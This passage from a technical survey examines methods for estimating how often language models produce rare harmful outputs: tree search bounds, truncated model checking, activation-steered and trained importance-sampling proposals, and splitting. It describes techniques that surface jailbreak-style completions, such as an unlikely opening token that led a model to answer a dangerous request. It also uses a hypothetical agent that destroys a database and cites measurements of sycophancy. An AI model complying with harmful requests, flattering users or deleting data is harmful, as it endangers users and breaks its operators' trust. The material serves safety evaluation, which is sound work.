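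On the arithmetic problems, the average bounds on the probability of a correct answer were 0.435 to 0.454 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.404 to 0.426 for Qwen3-30B and 0.395 to 0.439 for Qwen2.5-14B. These bounds prove only that Llama-3.3-70B does better than Qwen3-30B, because the range for Qwen2.5-14B overlaps with both of the others. The paper nevertheless describes the results as a clear ranking of all three models.

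### Why the upper bound stays loose

These searches covered at most 48 tokens, and the difficulty grows quickly with length. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step and always writes 32 tokens. A search needs about a million expansions to cover all prefixes of up to 19 tokens. At that point no output has ended, so unless the search has found violations, the unexplored mass is still 1.

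Real models are more predictable than this, but their outputs are also longer. If every token in a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^-23. When the model can phrase its answer in very many ways, any list small enough to store contains a negligible share of the total probability.

For rare events, tree search gives a useful upper bound only if it resolves almost all of the probability. To prove that a violation has a probability below one in a million, the search must find harmless outputs with a total probability above 0.999999. The probability mass that BEAVER prunes on average would alone keep the upper bound on a violation at 2% or more. Sampling 10,000 outputs without seeing a violation gives an upper bound of 0.03% with 95% confidence, whatever the outputs' length. Tree search is therefore most useful for lower bounds, where finding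 a small part of the tree can be enough.

### Searching where harm is likely

Nazeri and colleagues search directly for harmful branches, giving up the upper bound. Their search uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its next-token scores. In a transformer, a vector called the residual stream passes from layer to layer, and earlier research had found that its direction often reflects features of the text, such as harmfulness.

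To find the harmful direction for a given prompt, they sample 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from an unrestricted model. They average the residual-stream vectors of each group, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the difference to length one. The resulting vector $v$ is used to score each prefix $y$:

$$f(y)=\Big(\frac{b}{\text{length of }y}+\sum_{l}\cos\big(v,r^{(l)}(y)\big)\Big)\,P(y\mid c).$$

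Here $r^{(l)}(y)$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and the cosine measures how closely it aligns with the harmful direction. The constant $b$ lets the search explore short prefixes even if they look harmless at first. The factor $P(y\mid c)$ keeps the search from using its budget on branches that are harmful but almost impossible.

The algorithm uses the first half of its budget to repeatedly expand the prefix with the highest score, keeping its $K$ most likely continuations. When the judge labels a continuation as harmful, the algorithm adds that continuation's probability to the lower bound and stops exploring it. It uses the other half to extend promising leaves, always adding the most likely token, until the text becomes harmful or reaches 128 tokens.

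The lower bound holds even if the harmful direction is inaccurate, because the direction affects only which prefixes the algorithm visits, and the probabilities it adds up come from the model. But the algorithm must count each harmful prefix only once. As printed, the procedure for the second half of the budget doesn't remove a leaf after counting it, so a literal implementation could count the same leaf again and make the bound too high.

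In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a request for dangerous information. The judge labelled a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, direct sampling found no harmful output at any temperature, so its lower bound was always zero. The tree search gave these results:

| Temperature | Lower bound, $K=10$ | Lower bound, $K=20$ | Upper end of the sampling interval |
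|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10^-19 | 3.7 × 10^-19 | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 2.1 × 10^-10 | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10^-8 | 6.5 × 10^-8 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10^-7 | 2.8 × 10^-7 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10^-7 | 4.1 × 10^-7 | 0.052 |

The search proves that harmful responses are possible and finds examples that developers can use in further training. In one case, it found an unlikely opening token after which the model answered the request. But the search gives little information about how common such responses are. At a temperature of 1, their probability could be between about 4 in ten million and 5%.

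The lower bound from the tree search can be correct but far too low to use as an estimate. In two other experiments, on Llama 3.1 8B, direct sampling did find harmful outputs at a temperature of 1. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval was 0.024 in one experiment and 0.027 in the other, while the tree search gave bounds of 4 × 10^-9 and 6 × 10^-16, which are millions and trillions of times lower.

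The search settings can affect the bound as much as the model does. For Llama 3.1 8B, with the same request and temperature of 1 as in the table, increasing $K$ from 10 to 20 raised the bound from 1.3 × 10^-17 to 2.2 × 10^-7.

It is also unclear which distribution the bound refers to. The algorithm takes its next-token probabilities from the model "at temperature $T$ and top-$K$", but the paper doesn't say whether it rescales the kept probabilities to add up to one. Without rescaling, the result is a lower bound both for sampling from the full distribution and for top-$K$ decoding, because top-$K$ decoding can only make the kept paths more likely. With rescaling, it is a lower bound for top-$K$ decoding only. The effect of rescaling compounds along a path, so if the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, rescaling makes the path about eight times as likely. We can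 undo this by multiplying each path's probability by the total probability of the kept tokens at each step.

### What truncation leaves out

Two other methods explore a fixed part of the tree completely instead of searching for the best branches. Gross and colleagues keep the most likely tokens at each step until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$, but never more than $k$ tokens. They turn this tree into a Markov chain and use Storm, an existing program for checking such chains, to calculate the probability of a temporal-logic property. They send the dropped tokens to a terminal state and do not rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep.

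The calculation is exact for the truncated tree, but it gives only a lower bound on the model's own probability that something eventually happens. If the limit of $k$ tokens never takes effect, the tree retains at least $\alpha^n$ of the probability after $n$ tokens. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, $\alpha$ was 0.8 and the outputs had five tokens, so the guaranteed share was $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The chain had about 255,000 states and took 13 hours to build and check. The computed probability that male terms would outnumber female ones at some point was 0.0365, but the guarantee doesn't rule out a true value as high as 0.7.

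Gross and colleagues could have narrowed this range by reporting how much probability went to the terminal states. They did test the effect of the token limit $k$ on two-token outputs from Gemma-2B. With $\alpha=0.9$, raising $k$ from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the calculated probability from 0.004 to 0.005.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) apply the same truncation to harmful requests. They collect the dropped probability in a state labelled "unknown" and have a language model judge the texts at the leaves. Four open models refused all 100 requests under greedy decoding, but their harmful probabilities in the truncated tree differed by a factor of up to about 100: 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

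Kapoor and colleagues also checked these values against sampling. They combined 30 requests with 18 standard jailbreaks (prompt templates meant to get round safety training) and drew 100 outputs for each of the 540 combinations. A different judge labelled the outputs. The rank correlation between the tree values and the sampled rates of harm ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models, so the method is a reasonable way to rank prompts by risk.

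The absolute values are harder to interpret. In the experiments for which the paper states the settings, the tree had $\alpha=0.99$, $k=2$ and a depth of eight tokens. The top two tokens often have a total probability below 0.99, and the guarantee then fails, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. If their total is 0.9 at every step, the tree retains only 43% of the probability. Eight tokens are also too few to contain dangerous instructions, so the judge can assess whether the model has started to comply, but not whether the finished answer is harmful.

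### When the judge changes its verdict

BEAVER and the search by Nazeri and colleagues both stop at the first violation and count every continuation as a violation, so they rely on prefix closure. Prefix closure can fail even when the property seems simple. Suppose a judge checks the address in an output against a list of leaked addresses that includes "ann@example.co". The text matches once it reaches the final "o", but if the next letter is "m", the output contains a different address.

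For toxic text, Wadhwa and colleagues used a classifier whose score can fall as a text gets longer. They define an output as satisfying the property only if every prefix passes, so the bounds apply to the probability that the classifier flags some prefix, not the probability that it flags the finished output. The stereotype task has a similar problem, because a response can seem to agree at first but clearly disagree by the end.

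Judging only finished outputs would avoid the error, but each harmful branch would then stay in the unexplored mass until the search reached the end of that branch.

### Combining search with sampling

If the unexplored mass is too large to search, we can sample it. In the tree worked by hand, three expansions left a lower bound of 0.08 and open prefixes with a total probability of 0.43. We can draw an open prefix at random in proportion to its probability, let the model complete it, and repeat this 100 times. If 20 of the completions contain b, the estimate is

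$$0.08+0.43\times\frac{20}{100}=0.166.$$

The estimate's standard error is 0.43 × 0.04, or about 0.017. Drawing 100 outputs from the root instead would give a standard error of about 0.037. The search has already settled 57% of the probability, so only the remaining 43% contributes random error.

Boyd and colleagues developed a more elaborate version of this idea in 2022, before the searches described above. They started with beam search, which extends a limited number of likely prefixes one token at a time, discards the others, and gives a lower bound from the outputs it finds. They also tried keeping enough prefixes at each step to guarantee a chosen share of the probability, but the number of prefixes grew exponentially, and they left this variant out of their results.

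Their hybrid adds up the probabilities of the outputs that beam search finds and estimates the rest by importance sampling, which draws from a changed distribution and corrects for the change. To avoid counting an output twice, it sets the probabilities of the outputs already found to zero and adjusts the probabilities of the branches that lead to them. The estimate is correct on average, whereas the total from beam search alone is too low unless the search finds everything.

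They tested the methods on the probability that a given token first appears a particular number of steps ahead, from 3 to 11. The data were product reviews, app use, online courses and Shakespeare's works, with vocabularies of 29 to 98 tokens. For the same number of model runs, the hybrid had a lower median error than either beam search or importance sampling on all four datasets. Beam search did worst where the next token was hard to predict, and raising the temperature pushed its relative error towards 100%.

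With GPT-2's much larger vocabulary, beam search had a median error of 82% for a token four places ahead, even with a budget on the order of a thousand model runs. Importance sampling had an error of 13%. The changed distribution is easy to choose for this kind of event because we know which tokens are allowed at each place. The last place must have the given token, and the earlier places can have any other token. We don't know which tokens are allowed at each place when the event depends on a judge that reads whole answers for harmful content.

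## Importance sampling from a changed model

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, whose outputs have the property more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. We call the second model's distribution the proposal. Unlike tree search, importance sampling doesn't have to list outputs. For a rare property, it can need far fewer samples than direct sampling, but its estimate can also look precise when it is badly wrong.

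### The estimator

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of output $x$ under the original model and $q(x)$ its probability under the proposal. We draw $N$ outputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from $q$ and compute

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1_E(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $\mathbf 1_E(x)$ is 1 if $x$ has the property and 0 otherwise, and $w(x)$ is the importance weight. If an output is a thousand times as likely under the proposal as under the original model, its weight is 1/1000.

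The expected value of each term is

$$\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0}q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1_E(x)=\sum_{x\in E,\;q(x)>0}p(x).$$

This equals $P(E)$ if the proposal can produce every output in $E$ that the original model can. Under this support condition, the estimator is unbiased (correct on average). If the condition fails, the estimate is too low on average by the total probability, under the original model, of the outputs in $E$ that the proposal can't produce. Angell and colleagues state the condition for all outputs, but outputs outside $E$ contribute nothing to the estimate, so the proposal may leave them out. A proposal that samples from a full softmax meets the condition, but top-k or nucleus sampling can violate it.

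The toy model from the beginning, in which an output contains b with probability 0.163, illustrates the correction. Suppose the proposal draws b with probability 0.2 as the first token, 0.3 after a, and 0.5 after "a a", and otherwise draws a. Once b appears, the proposal follows the original model, so all later factors in the weight are 1.

| Output begins with | Original probability | Proposal probability | Weight |
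|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.010 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| a b | 0.045 | 0.24 | 0.188 |
| a a b | 0.108 | 0.28 | 0.386 |

The average contribution is 0.20 × 0.050 + 0.24 × 0.188 + 0.28 × 0.386 = 0.163, which matches the probability being estimated. The variance per sample is 0.024, against 0.136 for direct sampling, so the proposal gives the same precision with about a sixth of the samples.

### The ideal proposal

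*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) considers events among sequences of length $n$ whose probability shrinks exponentially with $n$, and the paper identifies the choice of a low-variance proposal as the central design problem. In principle the best choice is simple. It is the original model conditioned on the event, which gives each output in $E$ the probability

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{P(E)}$$

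and every other output probability 0. All weights then equal $P(E)$, so the variance is zero and a single sample gives the exact answer. But to compute that weight we would already need to know $P(E)$.

Building the ideal proposal token by token also requires the probability we want to find. After prefix $s$, the proposal draws token $u$ with probability $p(u\mid s)\,g(su)/g(s)$, where $g$ is the continuation probability. In the toy model, it draws "a" first with probability 0.90 × 0.17 / 0.163, or about 0.94, where 0.163 is the unknown probability. We can draw from the ideal proposal by sampling the original model and keeping only the outputs with the property, but each one takes as much computation as a hit in direct sampling.

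A practical proposal can only approximate the ideal. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe the relative variance, the variance divided by the square of the true value, as the most common measure of accuracy. Yang and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)}{P(E)^2}=\frac1N\left[\frac{1-q(E)}{q(E)}+\frac{\chi^2}{q(E)}\right],\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{x\in E}\frac{\big(q^*(x)-q(x\mid E)\big)^2}{q(x\mid E)}.$$

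The term $(1-q(E))/q(E)$ is large if the proposal rarely produces the event. The term with $\chi^2$ is large if the proposal produces the event's outputs in the wrong proportions, with some much too common and others much too rare. In the toy example the two terms are 0.39 and 0.52. Raising $q(E)$ to 1 would remove the first term, but $\chi^2$ could grow without limit if the proposal got there by repeating the same few bad outputs.

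### Long outputs

The weight of an output has one factor for every generated token:

$$w(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{q(x_t\mid c,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

Its logarithm is therefore a sum of $T$ log-ratios. Suppose these are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$, so the two models typically differ by about 10% on the probability of the token drawn. For large $T$ the log weight is roughly normal with variance $T\sigma^2$, which makes the weight roughly lognormal, with relative variance

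$$e^{T\sigma^2}-1.$$

At 100 tokens this is $e-1$, or about 1.7. At 1,000 tokens it is $e^{10}-1$, or about 22,000.

The average weight over all outputs from the proposal is 1, because $\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)/q(x)=1$. But for outputs of 1,000 tokens, half of the weights are below 0.007, and half of the average comes from weights above about 150. Only one output in 1,300 has a weight that large. A sample of 500 outputs has a 0.68 probability of containing no such output, and its average weight is then usually far too low. The same can happen with the weights of outputs that have the property.

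The approximation is rough because real log-ratios aren't independent, and the relative variance grows faster if they tend to have the same sign. The relative variance depends on the number of tokens drawn from a changed distribution. Yang and colleagues point out that a long prompt adds no factors because it is fixed. If the proposal changes only the first 100 tokens and then follows the original model, the relative variance stays at 1.7 however long the output is.

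Without a length cap, the variance can even be infinite, a danger of importance sampling that Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, also warns about. Suppose the original model writes a with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, while the proposal writes a with 0.8 and stops with 0.2. An output with $n$ a's adds

$$\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}=0.05\times 1.0125^n$$

to the mean squared weight. For the event "the number of a's is even", the sum over all even $n$ is infinite, although the support condition holds and the two models look almost alike.

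### Effective sample size

To judge a set of weighted samples, one usually computes the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the sums here run over the samples with the property. If all weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of hits. Four hits with weights 97, 1, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of only 1.06, because one of them determines almost the whole estimate. The estimated relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, so the effective sample size plays the part that the number of hits plays in direct sampling. It depends only on the weights that we happened to draw, however, and we will see below how badly this can mislead.

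### Steering the activations

Liu and colleagues note that most published methods for estimating rare outputs of language models construct a proposal. Angell and colleagues do this by activation steering, which shifts the network's internal activations along a direction associated with the target behaviour. More steering makes the behaviour more common but moves the proposal further from the original model.

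Two further settings keep the proposal close to the original:

- With switching, the steered model writes the first tokens and the original model writes the rest, so the later factors in the weight are exactly 1.
- With mixing, each token comes from the original model with probability $\alpha$ and from the steered model otherwise. No token's ratio can then exceed $1/\alpha$, which guarantees the support condition. It puts no useful limit on the weight of a whole output, though, because with $\alpha=0.1$ and 100 tokens the bound is $10^{100}$.

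To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues look for the proposal closest to the ideal one. They draw outputs with randomly chosen settings, and then pick the settings that minimise

$$-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1_E(x_i)\,\log q_\phi(x_i),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the settings and each $w(x_i)$ corrects for how $x_i$ was drawn. This favours proposals that give high probability to the harmful outputs that the original model is most likely to produce. They chose the settings on 10% of the requests and then used the same proposal for every request.

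They tested the method on the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier: two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with a reference value from 10,000 direct samples. Most estimates agreed well with the reference values. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and give the example that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability on the order of 10^-4. Yang and colleagues also describe the result as a gain of 10 to 20 times near 10^-4.

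The references are too noisy at that level to confirm this precisely. At a true probability of 10^-4, a reference sample of 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no hits. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference was zero, so the remaining references at this level are about 58% too high on average. The comparison is much more convincing for probabilities of 1% or 0.1% than for the rare cases that motivate the method.

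They also measured two unwanted traits, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20 leading questions for each trait, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. Estimates from weighted samples were at least as accurate as those from direct samples at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

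A judge's false positives affect the estimate more erratically here than in direct sampling. An ordinary refusal can have a weight near 1, because the original model often writes it. If the judge wrongly flags one such refusal among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by about 0.001, even if the true probability is one in a million. The flagged outputs with the largest weights are therefore worth checking first.

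Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer without a long chain of thought. They propose extending the method to reasoning models by including the reasoning tokens in the weight, even if the judge reads only the answer. That formula is correct, but a chain of thought may have thousands of tokens, so the lognormal calculation suggests that the method will work only if the proposal leaves the probabilities of most of those tokens unchanged.

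### Changing the parameters

Angell and colleagues need examples to find the steering direction, and outputs with the property to choose the settings. For a very rare event, finding such outputs may be as hard as estimating the probability. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, adds a small set of trainable parameters to a copy of the original model and adjusts them in repeated rounds.

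Training on the event itself would fail at first, because almost no sampled output has the property and the rest give no indication of which way to go. The method therefore uses a surrogate, a score that the training can increase gradually. If the event is that token $v$ appears within $L$ tokens, the surrogate is

$$S(x)=\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log q(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The network computes a probability for $v$ at every position, so this surrogate score can guide training even if no output has ever contained $v$. After training, the original yes-or-no rule still decides which outputs count, so a surrogate that also favours harmless outputs wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A surrogate that favours only some of the bad outputs is more dangerous, because training may make the others even rarer.

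In each round the method draws outputs from the current proposal and adjusts the parameters to increase the average of $S(x)-\lambda R(x)$. The regulariser $R$ measures how far the proposal has moved from the original model:

$$R(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sum_{u}q(u\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\,\log\frac{q(u\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p(u\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two next-token distributions, which is zero only if they are equal. $R$ penalises this divergence rather than the $\chi^2$ in the variance formula because the divergence depends mostly on outputs that the proposal produces often, so a batch drawn from the proposal can measure it fairly reliably. The largest contributions to $\chi^2$ come from outputs to which the proposal gives too little probability, which are the least likely to appear in such a batch.

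The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regulariser. If it is too small, the proposal settles on a few bad outputs, and if it is too large, the event stays rare. Yang and colleagues adjust it after each round by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,e^{\eta(\rho-\text{ESSr})},$$

where ESSr is the effective sample size divided by the number of samples, $\rho$ is a target and $\eta$ a step size. Widely unequal weights push ESSr below the target and so strengthen the regulariser. A minimum value keeps $\lambda$ from falling too far.

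Until 10% of a batch has the property, the rule uses the weights of all outputs and a target of 0.005. Afterwards it uses only the outputs that have the property and a target of 0.1. With the reported batches of 128 outputs, the ratio can't fall below 1/128, or about 0.0078. It is therefore always above the first target, and the rule can only weaken the regulariser in that phase. After 300 rounds they freeze the proposal and draw fresh outputs for the estimate.

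### Tests with known probabilities

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a Google model with about 2.6 billion parameters. In 246 of the events, a given token had to appear within 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Ten events required three given tokens, and the other 63 required a simple classifier to rate the text as profane.

The single-token events are useful for testing because we can estimate their probabilities accurately without ever seeing the token. We draw ordinary outputs from the original model and, instead of counting hits, add up the probability of $v$ at every position up to its first appearance. On average, this sum is exactly the probability that $v$ appears. In the toy model it is 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.54 × 0.20 = 0.163. With about a million outputs, the standard error was 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2, which has a probability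 of 4 × 10^-9. Such events don't require importance sampling in practice, but they let us check it at probabilities too small to estimate by counting hits.

For the error measure, Yang and colleagues repeat each estimate many times and take the 95th percentile of

$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat P}{P(E)}\right|.$$

A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. They prefer this to the mean squared error, which penalizes underestimates too little. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has one of 81. In one of their tests, the event with the worst estimates showed the largest improvement in mean squared error.

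The table gives the number of samples needed for a value of 1 with 10-token outputs from GPT-2. A gain of 12 means that direct sampling needs 12 times as many samples.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Weighted samples | Gain in samples | Gain in computing time, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token (mean of ten events) | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 87 million | 349 | 250,000 | 1,750 |
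| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| The same three in any order | 3.7 × 10^-6 | 800,000 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "and" in any order | 6.6 × 10^-3 | 455 | 256 | 1.8 | 0.007 |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the average gain on GPT-2 stayed above 800 at every output length and accuracy level shown, even counting training time. With 50-token outputs and the factor-of-ten target, this meant about 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 25 days. For common events, training takes far more time than it saves. The gains were also smaller for events that can happen in more ways (the two middle rows). For single tokens, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many weighted samples as GPT-2.

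With only 128 samples per estimate, the average 95th-percentile error was 1.17 orders of magnitude on the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7. For a typical event, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. This margin is wide, but the estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a hundred million from one in a million.

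These tests are more rigorous than those of the steering method, but the events are easier in one respect, because a token's own probability is an almost perfect surrogate for its appearance. No comparable surrogate exists for an event such as "the answer would help someone make a poison". For such events, Yang and colleagues suggest basing the surrogate on a necessary condition. For example, if the event is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate could be based on the appearance of a delete command. They also trained proposals that only steer the activations, and these had larger errors than the full method on 50-token outputs from GPT-2. They did not test the method of Angell and colleagues itself, because it needs outputs with the property, which are hard to find at such low probabilities.

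### A missed route

Suppose an agent can destroy a database in two ways. It overwrites the database with an old backup with probability 9 × 10^-6 and runs a delete command with probability 10^-6, so the true probability of destruction is 10^-5. A proposal model trained with delete commands in mind runs them in half of its outputs but almost never overwrites the database.

In 1,000 outputs from this proposal, about 500 contain a delete command. If the proposal has made them all more common by the same factor, each has weight 10^-6/0.5 = 2 × 10^-6. The estimate is

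$$\hat P=\frac{500\times 2\times10^{-6}}{1000}=10^{-6},$$

which is ten times too low. Yet the effective sample size is 500, the highest value possible with 500 hits, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 × 10^-6 to 1.06 × 10^-6.

The estimator can be unbiased and still be far from the truth in each run. Suppose the proposal overwrites the database with probability 10^-9, so the support condition holds. The original model does so with probability 9 × 10^-6, so each such output has weight 9 × 10^-6/10^-9 = 9,000. With 1,000 samples per run, about one run in a million contains such an output, and its estimate is about 9, which is impossible for a probability. All the other runs give estimates of about 10^-6. The estimator is unbiased only because the rare, huge estimates raise the average over all runs to the correct value.

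Statisticians knew of this problem long before language models. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that standard proposals can give estimates with higher variance than direct sampling, or even infinite variance. In all their examples, the rare event can occur in more than one way, and their remedy is to give explicit weight to the neglected ways. With a language model, we usually don't know all the ways the event can occur.

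Yang and colleagues saw a mild form of the effect when they trained a proposal for the token "connect" and applied it to other events. The error grew when they also accepted outputs containing alternative tokens, which the training had not made more common.

### Checks and their limits

Running the whole procedure on events with known probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did, can expose a method that tends to miss routes. But success on single tokens is only weak evidence that a method will work for a harmful answer, which can take many more forms.

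Another is to build several proposals from different examples or surrogates. In the database example, a proposal that favours overwriting would give an estimate of 9 × 10^-6, and the disagreement with 10^-6 would show that something is missing. Averaging the two estimates gives 5 × 10^-6, which is still too low. The better way is to draw half of the outputs from each proposal and compute every weight with the combined distribution,

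$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\tfrac12 q_1(x)+\tfrac12 q_2(x)},$$

which covers both routes and gives 10^-5. Dorman and colleagues note that importance sampling with such a mixture often goes by the name of umbrella sampling. If both proposals neglect the same route, they will agree on the same wrong answer.

We can also draw each whole output from the original model with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise from the changed model. Every weight is then at most $1/\alpha$, which token-by-token mixing, described above, does not guarantee, and the variance is at most about $1/\alpha$ times that of direct sampling. With $\alpha=0.1$, an output that overwrites the database has a weight of about 10. If one appeared among 1,000 samples, the problem would be obvious, because the estimate would jump to 0.01 and the effective sample size would fall to about 1. But the probability of that is only 0.0009. To find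 one with 95% probability, we would need about 3.3 million samples. About 330,000 of these would come from the original model, as many as direct sampling would need to find one.

Two checks that need less computation catch some errors. First, the average weight of all outputs, with or without the property, should be close to 1. A value far below 1 shows that the proposal misses a large part of what the original model writes. In the database example, the missing part has a probability of only 9 × 10^-6, which is far too small for this check to detect. Second, if a tree search finds distinct bad outputs whose total probability is clearly higher than the estimate, the estimate is too low.

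None of these checks proves that the proposal covers the event. A third way of destroying the database, for which nobody had examples, could leave all the check results unchanged. $N$ outputs from the original model without a hit limit the probability of that third way only to about $3/N$, so very low estimates need particular caution. Angell and colleagues report a probability of 5.0 × 10^-12 that Phi-4 answers one demeaning request harmfully. This may be right, or the steered model may have missed the most likely ways for Phi-4 to do so, and we can't tell which from their reference samples.

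We can get a lower bound without assuming anything about coverage. The estimate is never negative and its average is at most $P(E)$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20\,P(E)$ with probability at most 5%. Therefore, if we fix the proposal before drawing the samples, $\hat P/20$ is a valid 95% lower confidence bound on $P(E)$. In the database example this bound is 5 × 10^-8, which is correct but well below the true value of 10^-5. The upper end of the ordinary confidence interval is 1.06 × 10^-6, which is too low by a factor of nine.

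## Splitting and resampling partial outputs

Splitting methods draw every token from the original model, so they don't need a proposal. They generate many outputs in parallel, pause at intervals, copy the prefixes that seem most likely to lead to the event, and drop some of the others. Each prefix has a weight, and copying and dropping change the individual weights but keep their total at one. A run therefore has more samples where the event is likely, and each of these samples has a smaller weight.

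### What makes a prefix promising

The ideal measure of a prefix's promise is its continuation probability $g(s)$, the chance that it leads to the event. Because $g(s)$ equals the average of $g$ after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability, it stays the same on average as the model writes. In a single output, it rises and falls as the model adds tokens, until it reaches 1 or 0.

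Computing $g$ exactly is infeasible, and learning it from ordinary outputs isn't much easier because, as Yang and colleagues point out, an event with probability $\mu$ gives only about one positive example in $1/\mu$ outputs. But splitting only has to group prefixes with similar continuation probabilities, and it doesn't need to know the values. Within such a group, it hardly matters which prefixes we keep.

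The gain can be very large if the event comes about in visible stages. Suppose it has probability $10^{-6}$ and requires six stages of equal length, each with probability 0.1. We start 1,000 outputs, and about 100 of them pass the first stage. We copy each of these about ten times to get back to 1,000, run the second stage, and so on. The estimate is the product of the six pass rates, and its relative variance is about

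$$6\times\frac{1-0.1}{1000\times 0.1}=0.054,$$

which means a relative error of 23%. The run generates as many tokens as 1,000 complete outputs would. Direct sampling needs about 18.5 million outputs for the same precision.

### One round with four walkers

Liu and colleagues apply a splitting method called Weighted Ensemble to language models. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. The method keeps a fixed number $N$ of prefixes, called walkers, which all start empty with weight $1/N$. Between one checkpoint and the next, it does the following:

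1. Propagate: the original model extends every walker by a set number of tokens. The weights stay the same.
2. Bin: a rule sorts the walkers into bins. Let $W_b$ be the total weight in bin $b$.
3. Resample: each occupied bin receives a number of places $n_b$, at least one, and the places add up to $N$. For each place, the method draws a walker from the bin with probability proportional to its weight and copies it.
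4. Reweight: every copy in bin $b$ gets the weight $W_b/n_b$, so the bin keeps its total.

After the last stretch of text there is no resampling. The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that have the property.

Take four walkers with weight 0.25 each. The user has asked for something dangerous, and after a few tokens the walkers look like this:

| Prefix | Continuation probability | Bin |
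|---|---|---|
| "I can't help" | 0 | refusing |
| "Sorry, but" | 0.002 | refusing |
| "That is illegal" | 0.001 | refusing |
| "Sure, first" | 0.1 | complying |

The method has access only to the bins, whose total weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and not to the middle column. Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of places, which here means two each. Random draws from the three refusals fill the two refusing places, with weight 0.375 each. "Sure, first" fills both complying places, with weight 0.125 each.

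The model then finishes all four outputs. If one copy of "Sure, first" leads to harm and the other three outputs don't, the estimate is 0.125. Without resampling, only one walker would have had this prefix, and it would have contributed either 0.25 or nothing. Given these four prefixes, the estimate's expected value is 0.02575 with or without resampling, but resampling lowers its variance from 0.0058 to 0.0031. The refusals contribute slightly more variance than before, but this hardly matters because they rarely lead to harm.

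### Why the bins can't bias the estimate

The proof follows one quantity through the run, the weighted sum of the walkers' continuation probabilities:

$$S=\sum_i w_i\,g(s_i).$$

At the start every prefix is empty, so $S$ is exactly the probability we want. Propagation doesn't change $S$ on average, because the original model draws the new tokens and $g$ equals the average of its later values. Resampling doesn't change it on average either. Each of the $n_b$ copies in bin $b$ has weight $W_b/n_b$ and is a copy of walker $i$ with probability $w_i/W_b$, so the bin's expected contribution afterwards is

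$$n_b\cdot\frac{W_b}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}\frac{w_i}{W_b}\,g(s_i)=\sum_{i\in b}w_i\,g(s_i),$$

which is what it was before. At the end every $g$ is 1 or 0, and $S$ is the estimate.

This argument holds however we choose the bins and the numbers of places, even if we change the rule during the run, provided that each choice uses only what has happened so far and gives every occupied bin at least one place. A bad rule makes the estimate noisier, but it remains correct on average. Because the estimate is never negative, the bound from the previous section applies, so a twentieth of the estimate is a valid 95% lower confidence bound.

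### When it beats direct sampling

Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate is a sum of two terms:

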